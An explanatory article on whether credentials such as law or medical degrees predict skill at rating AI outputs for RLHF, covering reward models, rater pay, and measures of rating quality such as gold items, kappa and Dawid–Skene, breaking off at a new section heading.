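# Do academic backgrounds such as philosophy, law or journalism predict skill at rating AI outputs?

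## What do raters of AI outputs do, and who is hired to do it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a lot of information, but does not make it good at answering questions. Developers then improve its answers, largely by paying people to compare, score or criticise them and training the model on the results. The general word for these people is raters, though papers and job advertisements also call them annotators, labelers, AI trainers or prompt reviewers.

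In the early 2020s developers relied heavily on crowdworkers, who sign up through an open online platform and usually need no degree. By 2026 recruiters were advertising for lawyers, physicians, journalists and soil scientists, selecting raters by credentials such as a degree, a licence or a professional record. Recruiters who select this way are assuming that credentials predict skill at rating. That could be true for some rating tasks and false for others, so it helps to look first at how developers use raters' judgements.

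### From one comparison to a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, divide it into two steps. The developer first trains a reward model on many people's choices between pairs of texts, then optimises the language model against the reward model.

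Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit because the carpet is worn. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A explains that landlords usually cannot charge for ordinary wear, and asks where the tenant lives. Answer B reaches the same conclusion at greater length and cites a statute that does not exist. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer stores the question, the two answers and the choice as one record of preference data.

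On its own the record is of little use, because the model will go on to write millions of answers that no rater ever sees. The developer therefore trains the reward model to stand in for the raters. It takes a question and an answer as input and gives out a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

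`P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))`

The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The scores have no natural zero, so adding ten to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become more probable under this formula, with larger adjustments for less expected choices. If the reward model gives A a 90% chance of being picked and the rater picks A, the adjustment is proportional to the remaining 10%. If the rater picks B, the adjustment is nine times as large and in the opposite direction. An unexpected choice therefore has a large effect, which is the same whether the rater spotted something subtle or misread the question.

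In the second step, the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes answers to new questions. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to produce more of the kinds of answer that score well. Raters take no part in this step. Developers usually limit how far the policy can move from its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation. Lambert and colleagues list over-optimisation as a known fault, in which the policy's text keeps changing after the reward model has stopped giving it higher scores.

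The formula also shows that random choices by raters have a different effect from a mistake most raters share. If nine in ten careful raters would prefer answer A, the best-fitting scores for the two answers are about 2.2 apart. If a fifth of the raters then choose at random, A's share falls to 82% and the gap to about 1.5, but A still scores higher, and with enough comparisons the developer will find that out. But if the statute in answer B impresses most raters and 60% of them prefer B, the reward model will score B higher, and hiring more raters of the same kind will only make the wrong ranking more certain. Legal training might well protect against this second error, but it is much less obvious why it would protect against the first, which is a matter of attention.

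### When the rater writes the criteria

A comparison records which answer was better but not why. A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, supplies the reasons, and by early 2026 expert raters were regularly writing rubrics as part of their work. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now rates for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers. Chiao questions a model as a patient would and as a doctor would, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade the answers against a rubric that they write after consulting others in their field.

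Once the criteria exist on paper, the developer no longer needs the expert to apply them. A second model can do the grading. For the tenant's question a lawyer might award five points for saying that ordinary wear is not normally chargeable and three for asking about the jurisdiction, and take off six for citing a law that does not exist. The grading model decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the sum of the points divided by the highest possible total. Answer A gets eight out of eight. Answer B gets five minus six, which a developer would probably round up to zero. (The grading model still has to notice that the statute is an invention. The rubric points it to the question but does not supply the knowledge.)

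This changes the rater's job in a way that matters for hiring. In a comparison, the rater only has to recognise the better of two answers. To write a rubric, the rater must state in advance what a good answer must contain, and a model then applies those words literally, many thousands of times. If the lawyer forgets a criterion, the grading model will not check any answer for it. Specialist knowledge plausibly matters more for writing rubrics than for comparing answers, though that is a conjecture, and a study of one task does not settle the question for the other.

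Mercor's experts also write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the company's pay published by Dagens PS. "Rating" in 2026 therefore covers at least choosing, scoring, writing criteria and setting problems, and recruiters' advertisements tend not to distinguish between these tasks.

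### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

The first well-known RLHF projects for language models selected raters differently. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI gave candidates screening tests and checked how closely their judgements matched those of its researchers. It also reported the education and nationality of the raters it hired. In the same year, Anthropic chose crowdworkers by the quality of the dialogues they wrote with its model, rather than by their agreement with its staff.

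Both companies tested candidates on a sample of the work, but the tests favoured different people. Choosing raters who agree with the researchers gives a developer consistent data, but it also builds in the researchers' opinions, because a candidate loses marks for being right where the researchers are wrong. Such a candidate could pass Anthropic's test, but that test measured judgement only indirectly, since someone can hold an excellent conversation with a chatbot and still choose carelessly between two answers. It was therefore unclear what a developer should look for in a rater, even leaving credentials aside.

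### The market for expert raters in 2026

Business Insider (2026) obtained a spreadsheet from an OpenAI project that ran through the hiring platform Handshake. Its 439 rows of occupations include commercial pilots, music directors, geoscientists, soil scientists and sculptors. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* adds air traffic controllers, litigators, improv actors, photo editors and venture capitalists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists journalists, coders, legal experts and investment bankers among the people whom platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier supply to OpenAI and Meta.

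Mercor gets the most press coverage of the companies that hire these experts. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor, which it values at $10 billion, places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Dagens PS, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims a network of over 100,000 physicians, lawyers, engineers and scientists, and says developers want three to four times as many experts as he can supply. He has a commercial interest in both claims. Specialists have also become common on Prolific, a British platform for online data work. They make up 30% of its participants, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS, which cites Bloomberg.

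The most widely repeated pay figure, $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, comes from the same Bloomberg report. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) shows that this is the top of an advertised range. Most published rates have the same weakness, because they record what a listing offers and not what people earn. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives further examples from Mercor's listings, which the table lists with the others.

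| Work | US dollars an hour | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | advertised ceiling | PYMNTS, relaying Bloomberg |
| Psychiatry experts | up to 350 | one Mercor listing | CBS News |
| Physicians | 110–250 | Mercor's advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | advertised rate | PYMNTS, relaying Bloomberg |
| Lawyers | 60–150 | Mercor's advertised range | Dagens PS |
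| Poets | up to 150 | Mercor listing | Mint |
| Software engineers | up to 120 | advertised ceiling | PYMNTS, relaying Bloomberg |
| Generalists | 50 | Mercor listing | CBS News |
| AI trainers on average | 31 | Mercor's compilation from job sites | Dagens PS |

The top rows of this table cover a small part of the workforce. Deel, an international hiring and payroll company, found that 30% of AI trainers earn between $15 and $20 an hour and only 6% earn more than $100, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. Advertised pay is higher. The median of 3,262 advertised rates is $50 in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's running count, which is also what Mercor offers generalists. The generalist job includes checking AI search results for errors, and the requirements CBS News quotes are a "quality-obsessed mindset"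 and strong writing and reasoning.

A professional background can also get someone hired for work that makes little use of it. Mint interviewed a video editor who answered an advertisement offering video editors up to $45 an hour and has since spent about six months captioning clips and rating generated videos. A contractor in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* felt he was not using his journalism skills at all.

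### What OpenAI's contractors do

The most detailed public account of current rating work is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report based on leaked documents for the technology news site 404 Media. It describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. The username is hidden, but the contractor sometimes sees a summary of the user's past requests. OpenAI's guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help, and reads as "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

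According to the Italian site Punto Informatico, which relayed the report, the contractor compares four replies, notes at least three points on which they fit or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants, and scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), with particular attention to medical, legal or financial answers that cite no sources. Four scores give up to six pairwise comparisons, which a developer could use directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, though it is not known whether OpenAI does this.

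Much of what the contractors enforce is a house style. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* lists less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language among the targets. It also reports a contractor's complaint that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. The same contractor said the pay was more than $50 an hour, close to Mercor's rate for generalists. A law degree would help with some of these prompts. The rest seem to require close reading and keeping up with changing instructions, and there is no strong reason to expect a lawyer to do that better than another careful reader.

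Project Lily is one of several projects. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some contractors only review others' work, and part of their job is to catch those who use a chatbot to do their rating. Several people have lost their contracts for doing this.

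### What recruiters claim and what they have shown

Recruiters openly say that they value expertise. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company hires its experts "for their expertise and judgement" and called both essential to the progress of AI. Foody told CBS News that a model should be able to give good advice on a chess match or on the wine for dinner, and that chess champions and wine hobbyists can teach it to. This is a sensible reason to expect experts to rate better, at least where an answer depends on facts that outsiders lack. But to show that credentials improve rating, a recruiter would have to give the same answers to people with and without the credential and check both groups' ratings against a result it had grounds to trust, and neither statement mentions such a comparison.

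Business Reporter's *Bridging the instruction gap* (2026), a press release about an article by Prolific's Jasmehr Bhatia, argues that today's models need domain experts who can judge whether the reasoning is sound as well as whether the answer looks right. It cites "new industry research" without naming it. It also argues that experts often fail because they lack context. A cardiologist who assesses a diagnostic model, for example, has to know whether the model is for emergency triage or routine screening. Prolific proposes calibration, training and regular feedback to address this. If so, experts gain some of their rating skill after they are hired, and a developer could presumably give the same training to people without the credential.

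Pay is probably not a usable measure of skill at rating. Developers may well have private data that justify offering $250 an hour, but a physician's rate has to compete with what physicians earn elsewhere, however well they rate. One doctor who works for Mercor told Fast Company, as Dagens PS relates, that the hourly pay matches his medical salary. Platforms also disagree on price. For law, medicine and finance together, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24. That category mixes quite different jobs, so the gap exaggerates the disagreement.

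Mercor tests applicants as well as reading their CVs. An AI system interviews them by video, and the company asks a small percentage to share their screens and show their work, according to Mint. This could select good raters better than a degree requirement does, but outsiders would need to know how interview results relate to later rating, which Mercor's quoted statements don't cover.

Developers disclose very little. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, which hid the stage at which human values enter the system. Job postings for raters typically omit the developer's name, and CBS News reports that those who take the work must sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI and Handshake did not answer Business Insider's questions about the 439 occupations. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review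 to improve its models, but that does not reveal who the reviewers are or how the company picks them. OpenAI published the education and nationality of its InstructGPT raters in 2022, but public knowledge of their successors in 2026 comes largely from leaked guides, a stray spreadsheet and contractors who spoke without permission.

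## What counts as good rating, and how is it measured?

OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests to choose their raters in 2022, and neither test was obviously wrong. Whether someone rates well depends on what the developer wants the ratings for. It may want raters who apply its own standards, who know things its staff don't, or who can speak for the public. Someone who is excellent for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

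### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters, called extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters judge answers as the model's designers would if they had time to read them all. Designers who think a rater got an answer wrong can overrule the rater, since the aim was to reproduce the designers' own view. In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something new, which may be a fact (whether a dose of medicine is right) or an opinion common in some community (whether people would find a joke offensive). Designers who ignore these raters lose information. In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, a random or representative sample of the public whose decision gives the designers a reason to act even if they disagree with it.

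Each role calls for different people and different checks:

| Role | Typical question | Whom to hire | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | people who judge as the designers would | agreement with the designers; agreement between raters |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | people who know the subject | agreement between raters |
| Evidence about community views | Would most people find this offensive? | a representative sample, or people who know the community well | neither |
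| Authority | Should the model take a side on this political question? | a random or representative sample | neither |

Agreement is the wrong check for raters who represent the public, because a fair sample should disagree about as much as the public does. Coyne links trusted answers to the extension role because designers usually write those answers. A trusted answer taken from a pharmacology handbook, for example, would presumably be a fair check on factual evidence too.

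Credentials are obviously useful in only one of these rows, evidence about facts. They can also help in the extension role if the designers want the model to get law or medicine right. In that case, Coyne thinks designers should select raters for that ability, not for resemblance to themselves. It is hard to see what a degree would add on matters of tone or company policy.

Real projects mix these roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence because it mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But OpenAI also asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that it wanted their independent knowledge, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters in a chat channel, which made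 their judgements less independent. Raters told to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may also be unsure whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or the standards of the community. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree, in which case some apparently poor rating is the result of poor instructions.

Coyne's remedy is to split the task. Lawyers could judge whether an answer to the tenant's question about the deposit gets the law right, and people trained in the house style could judge its tone. This costs more than asking everyone which answer is better, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give tone relative to legal accuracy. Coyne leaves that question open.

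### Can developers identify good judges?

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) focuses on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. By following the arguments and checking the disputed facts, a strong judge might reach correct answers they could never have worked out alone, but a weak judge would reward whichever system exploited their biases. Irving and Askell suspected that the method would work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it, though they called this an intuition and didn't know which side of the threshold people were on.

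So they asked whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones, whether a person who judges well in one subject also judges well in others, and whether training helps. These questions also apply to ordinary rating. To find good judges, they proposed comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time to think, or of known experts. They wanted a filter that would work without a source of truth, but noted that experimenters would need one to test it. They also warned that a filter could bias the choice of judges.

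They were cautious about credentials, writing that domain expertise "may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate". They noted evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They added that expertise often doesn't carry over to another field, though the ability to evaluate an argument might. A recruiter who hires a lawyer to rate answers about gardening is assuming that this ability carries over.

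Hopes for training raters came from research on forecasting. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals for years, and a short course in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. The analogy is reasonable but loose, because every forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, while most judgements about which of two answers is better are never settled that way. Developers have therefore come up with several substitutes for a known outcome.

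### Gold items

Developers mix gold items, which are test items with trusted answers, into raters' ordinary work. A rater's score is the share of gold items on which they give the trusted answer. A low score usually means that the rater is careless or has misunderstood the guidelines. It can also mean that some of the trusted answers are wrong, in which case a developer that drops low scorers may lose its best raters.

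Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out two requirements for a golden question. Its answer should be certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they thought about it. It should also look like the rest of the work, or raters will spot it and pay attention only there. They suggest using from a few tens to a hundred golden questions, and finding candidates by keeping the comparisons where an existing reward model's prediction is furthest from 50:50. They tried one reward model on six sets of preference data. On most of them, among the 10% of comparisons where the model was most confident, it matched the human choice more than 90% of the time.

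They then ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, comparing gold items of this kind with a common survey check, an instruction to select a particular option. For each kind of check, they compared how accurately raters who passed every check and raters who failed at least one judged the ordinary items. The gap was wider with the gold items, so these were better at picking out careful raters. The evidence is modest because it comes from 90 people and one dataset, but it fits the theory.

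Short tests also have a large margin of error. If a rater scores a proportion p on n gold items, the 95% margin is approximately:

`margin = 1.96 × sqrt(p × (1 - p) / n)`

For a rater who scores 80% on 50 items, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points (1.96 × 0.057), so their true accuracy could easily be from 69% to 91%. If a hundred raters with a true accuracy of exactly 80% took this test, the luckiest would probably score above 90% and the unluckiest below 70%, and a recruiter who hired the top ten would be selecting for luck. Distinguishing a rater with 80% accuracy from one with 85% takes over 400 items each. A short test is still good for catching people who don't read the answers, since someone who guesses between two options will score 80% on 50 items less than once in 50,000 attempts.

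Longer tests are not a full solution, because raters adjust their effort to them. If a bonus depends on passing, a rater comfortably above the pass mark can save effort by letting their score fall towards it. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that this makes extra gold items much less useful. If raters' effort were fixed, the element of chance in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of items n grew. When raters adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 50 items to 200 cuts it by a little over half.

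A more serious problem for judging credentials is that gold items need certain answers, and the items everyone is certain about are mostly easy. They test attention but are of little use for measuring whether a lawyer would notice an invented statute. Using a reward model to select them makes this worse, because a model trained on the choices of people who were impressed by the statute will assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Testing expertise requires hard items whose answers specialists have established independently, and these are expensive.

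### Agreement with researchers or experts

A developer can also have a researcher or senior rater judge the same items as the rater being assessed and count how often the two agree. InstructGPT's screening did this, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. This is the right measure for the extension role, but in the other roles the researcher may be wrong when they disagree.

It also takes more checking than one might expect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater by one number, η, the share of items that they read carefully. On the rest, they pick at random. Even a careful rater won't always agree with the expert, because many comparisons are a matter of taste. The chance of agreement is:

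`P(rater agrees with expert) = (1 + c × η) / 2`

The value c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert tend to favor the same answer. If both choose the more popular answer 70% of the time, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A rater who reads 90% of items carefully then agrees with the expert 57.2% of the time, and one who reads only 60% carefully agrees 54.8% of the time. The expert would have to check about 1,700 items to tell these two raters apart with reasonable confidence. If the comparisons are clear enough that careful raters and the expert both choose the popular answer 95% of the time, the two raters' agreement rates are 86% and 74%, and the expert would need to check far fewer items.

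Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated the best that any examiner could do on four sets of preference data, even one who knew how the whole population would vote. On three of the sets, even the best examiner had to check 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. A rater might produce 1,000 judgements a week. They point out that a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred of those might as well have the experts do the rating, and it would then need some way to check the experts.

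### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement needs no expert. The developer gives the same items to several raters and counts how often they choose the same answer. Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all two-way comparisons, so researchers usually correct for chance. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa:

`kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)`

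If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46, slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even raters who are each right 84% of the time would agree on only 73% of comparisons if they made their mistakes independently. Two raters who share a bias and are right much less often could also agree on 73%, and kappa would be the same for both pairs.

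Different corrections for chance agreement give different results on the same data. *MATCH* (2026) had two experts in each of several academic fields judge whether concept labels were relevant to articles. Overall, the paired experts agreed 76% of the time. One version of kappa, which fixes chance agreement at 50%, gives 0.52, while Gwet's AC1, another common coefficient, gives 0.66. AC1 was 0.87 in biochemistry and 0.22 in mathematics. It may be harder to say which concepts are relevant to a mathematics article, so the low figure doesn't show that mathematicians are bad raters.

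Kappa can also be very low when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each flag 5% of answers as unsafe and agree on 92% of all answers, kappa is only 0.16, because chance agreement is already 90.5%. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about the flags, since both raters flagged only one in nine of the answers that either flagged, but it is a misleading measure of the raters' general care. For this reason, *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports raw agreement. Its three in-house raters all gave the same score 81% of the time. The project also removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks, and compared the team with more experienced raters on 210 gold items, where the team's accuracy averaged 91%. Using several measures together seems sensible, because each has different faults.

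Similar totals are weaker evidence of agreement than matching choices on individual questions. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), human raters preferred the larger of two language models on 63 of 100 questions, and a panel of three AI models preferred it on 66. But the humans and the panel made the same choice on only 74 questions, which works out to a kappa of about 0.43.

Some evidence suggests that agreement can identify experts. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of seizure detection in newborns, simulated groups of expert and non-expert raters and tried several tests for telling them apart. Average kappa scored between 0.96 and 0.99, where passing everyone would have scored 0.66. But the researchers had decided who the simulated experts were and how they erred. Real experts agree less consistently. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for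 evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), kappa was 0.48 between two human experts and 0.59 between an AI judge and an expert. The paper warns against concluding that the AI judge was better than the experts, since it only agreed with a group whose members disagreed among themselves.

Agreement also rises when raters resemble one another, whether or not they are right.

### Self-consistency

Instead of comparing raters with other people, a developer can compare them with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose slipping some items into a rater's work twice and counting how often the two choices match:

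`P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η × (1 - δ) / 2`

The new term, δ, accounts for careful raters sometimes changing their minds about close calls. If δ is 0.1, a rater who reads 90% of items carefully repeats their choice 90.5% of the time, and one who reads 60% carefully repeats it 77% of the time. About 40 repeated items are enough to tell them apart, compared with the 1,700 expert checks needed in the 70:30 example. The method costs little and doesn't penalise raters for unusual tastes.

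Self-consistency reveals carelessness only if careless raters choose at random. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer is perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the answers the second time, and someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent even after a swap. Raters may also remember the item and repeat their earlier choice without thinking. Measuring self-consistency therefore identifies erratic raters but misses steady errors, which legal or medical training is supposed to reduce.

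A rater's consistency can be measured without repeating items. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared pairs of replies to a claim. Each saw a different set of pairs, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement between them. Instead, they ranked the replies separately for each evaluator, based on wins and losses, and 83–89% of an evaluator's choices fitted that person's own ranking. A ranking will always partly fit the choices it was made from, so the researchers also shuffled the choices 1,000 times to see how well random choices would fit.

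Some inconsistency among raters is normal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in two public preference datasets, the typical rater, not just a few unreliable ones, treated similar prompts inconsistently.

### The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index

A rater who gives every answer the same score is perfectly consistent and completely useless. Psychologists who study expertise have an index that deals with this. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* notes that it is easy to identify experts where a gold standard exists, but that such standards are rare in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts there. Weiss and Shanteau proposed in 2003 that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. *Criteria for performance evaluation* gives the index as a ratio:

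`CWS = discrimination / inconsistency`

A simple way to calculate the index is to have a rater score several answers twice. Discrimination is the variance of the answers' average scores, and inconsistency is the average variance of each answer's two scores. Suppose two raters each score three answers twice on a scale from 1 to 7. Rater X gives them 2 and 2, 4 and 5, and 7 and 6. Rater Y gives them 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 5 and 5. Both changed two of their three scores by one point, so both have an inconsistency of 0.33. But X's averages have a variance of 5.1 and Y's have a variance of 0.08. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives an index of about 15 for X and 0.25 for Y.

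Researchers use the index to rank people. Herowati and colleagues (2017) describe its underlying idea of expertise as the ability to repeatedly tell similar cases apart. The index would suit projects such as OpenAI's Project Lily, where contractors score replies from 1 to 7. But it doesn't measure whether the rater is responding to the right differences, so a rater who scored answers by counting the words would do extremely well on it.

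### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating how accurate several raters are when nobody knows the right answers. It needs several people to judge each item, and works like this:

1. Take the majority's answer to each item as provisionally correct.
2. Compare each rater with these provisional answers and estimate how often they make each kind of mistake, such as choosing A when B is correct.
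3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the first vote makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of A. Each vote for B divides those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The final odds are 9 / 2.25, or 4 to 1, so A has an 80% probability of being right. The method is good at finding careless raters in a mostly careful group, and it can distinguish someone who misses unsafe answers from someone who flags too many answers.

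It fails when most raters share a bias. For example, ten raters might judge 100 comparisons, in 30 of which the worse answer cites a law that doesn't exist. Seven raters always prefer that answer, and the other three, who are lawyers, never do. All ten are right about the remaining 70. Because the majority is wrong on 30 comparisons, the first round gives the seven an accuracy of 100% and the lawyers 70%, which is the reverse of the truth. The next round then gives the lawyers less weight. Further rounds won't correct this, because the model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the right answer is fixed. Under that assumption, seven people are much less likely than three to make the same 30 mistakes by coincidence.

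The assumption of independence often fails, even among experts. If two raters have error rates e₁ and e₂ and err independently, they should disagree on a fraction e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the items, or 32% if each is wrong a fifth of the time. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applied this test to ten experts who compared the structures of materials. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less than the formula predicts. The paper takes this as a sign that the experts shared a criterion, which in that case may have been a good one. Some comparisons may also be hard for everyone, which would have the same effect, so the paper repeats the test among comparisons of similar difficulty. Either explanation is a problem for Dawid–Skene. To correct a shared bias, a developer needs information from outside the group, such as gold items on which the majority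 is known to be wrong.

### Planted errors

Testers can also create a trusted answer by inserting a mistake, such as a wrong dose or an invented case, into a sound text and seeing whether the rater finds it. Nobody then has to decide which of two answers is better overall. Irving and Askell recommended something similar for judges of debates. The experimenter picks questions to which they know the answer and the judge doesn't, and has one debater argue for a plausible falsehood. The judge needs some facts to check, and the lying debater shouldn't reveal the lie through tone or hesitation.

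The tester must include clean texts too, because a rater who calls everything wrong will find every error. A standard way to combine the two results, from the psychology of perception, is:

`sensitivity = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)`

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rater who finds 80% of planted errors but also flags 60% of clean texts has a sensitivity of 0.6. A rater who finds 70% of the errors and flags 10% of clean texts is a much better checker, with a sensitivity of 1.8.

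This is probably the most direct test of whether expertise helps with facts, since a lawyer and a layperson can look for the same invented case. But it only covers errors the tester thought of, and finding an error is different from deciding how much it matters. Raters can also fail for reasons other than gullibility. When Irving and Askell tried an informal debate between computer scientists, a layperson who was present picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question.

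### The accuracy of a reward model

Developers collect ratings to train models, so they could judge raters by the models that result. A developer would give the same comparisons to two groups, train a separate reward model on each group's choices, and test both models on new comparisons with trusted verdicts on which answer is better. Each group's score would be the share of test comparisons in which its reward model scores the better answer higher. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, so this measure doesn't penalize slightly careless but unbiased raters too heavily.

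Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that there is no practical way to judge an individual rater by a model's performance, because developers pool each person's choices with those of many other people, and often with data from AI systems. Even for groups, this method is only as reliable as the test answers. If these come from the same raters who supplied the training data, a reward model that has learned their bias will look accurate.

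A good reward model doesn't guarantee a good chatbot either. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared how human raters and models rank 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, when these conflict. On Anthropic preference data about harmlessness, their two reward models ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. They then used the reward models to train two language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, which differed from the humans on 71% and 44% of the pairs, up from 69% and 39% before this training. The reward models had learned the human raters' priorities but the language models apparently had not, and better raters would not have fixed that.

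### When principles conflict

Most of these measures assume that one answer is better. Buyl and colleagues tried to find out how often a developer's principles determine which one it is. In their example, a user is tired and can't concentrate. One reply lists possible causes, including a brain tumour, another tells the user to relax and get some sleep, and a third recommends a doctor. Which is best depends on whether the rater gives most weight to accuracy, reducing anxiety or referring people to experts. Buyl and colleagues call this room for the rater's own judgement "discretion", by analogy with judges.

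Researchers took 21 principles from a project that had consulted the public, and asked GPT-4o which of two answers better followed each one. They called the result consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, conflict if two principles favoured different answers, and indifference if no principle favoured either. Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of the comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public set of safety comparisons.

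Where there was consensus, they measured how often raters went against it:

`arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices where there is consensus`

The result was 28.9% for Anthropic's data and between 14% and 20% for PKU's, depending on whether raters were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. It is probably too harsh to count all of these choices as errors, or to call them arbitrary, as the paper does. The datasets came without a full list of principles, so the researchers had to choose their own, and a rater may have had a good reason that the 21 principles don't cover. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers. It went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus was made up of its own judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against that consensus in 9% and 16% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data.

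Where principles conflict, the paper measures which one wins:

`supremacy of P over Q = share of conflicts between P and Q in which the rater sides with P`

Anthropic's raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won every time. Being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected in data about avoiding harm. The wording of the task also mattered. PKU's raters ordered 26% of the pairs of principles differently from their overall judgements when they judged which answer was more helpful, and 32% differently when they judged which was safer. This supports Coyne's advice to ask about each quality separately.

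These figures describe priorities, and no order of priorities is obviously more skilful than another. A physician can judge better than most people whether tiredness might be a sign of a tumour, but can't settle from medical training alone how much a chatbot should frighten someone in order to be thorough. The developer can set the priority and ask raters to follow it, or ask a representative group to decide. If it does neither and uses such a comparison as a gold item, raters who fail the item may be competent but disagree with whoever wrote the answer.

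## Do education and declared expertise predict rating quality in AI annotation data?

Some rating datasets record each rater's education, so researchers can look for a link between education and good rating without hiring anyone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which found that typical raters treated similar prompts inconsistently.

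### Level of education and consistency

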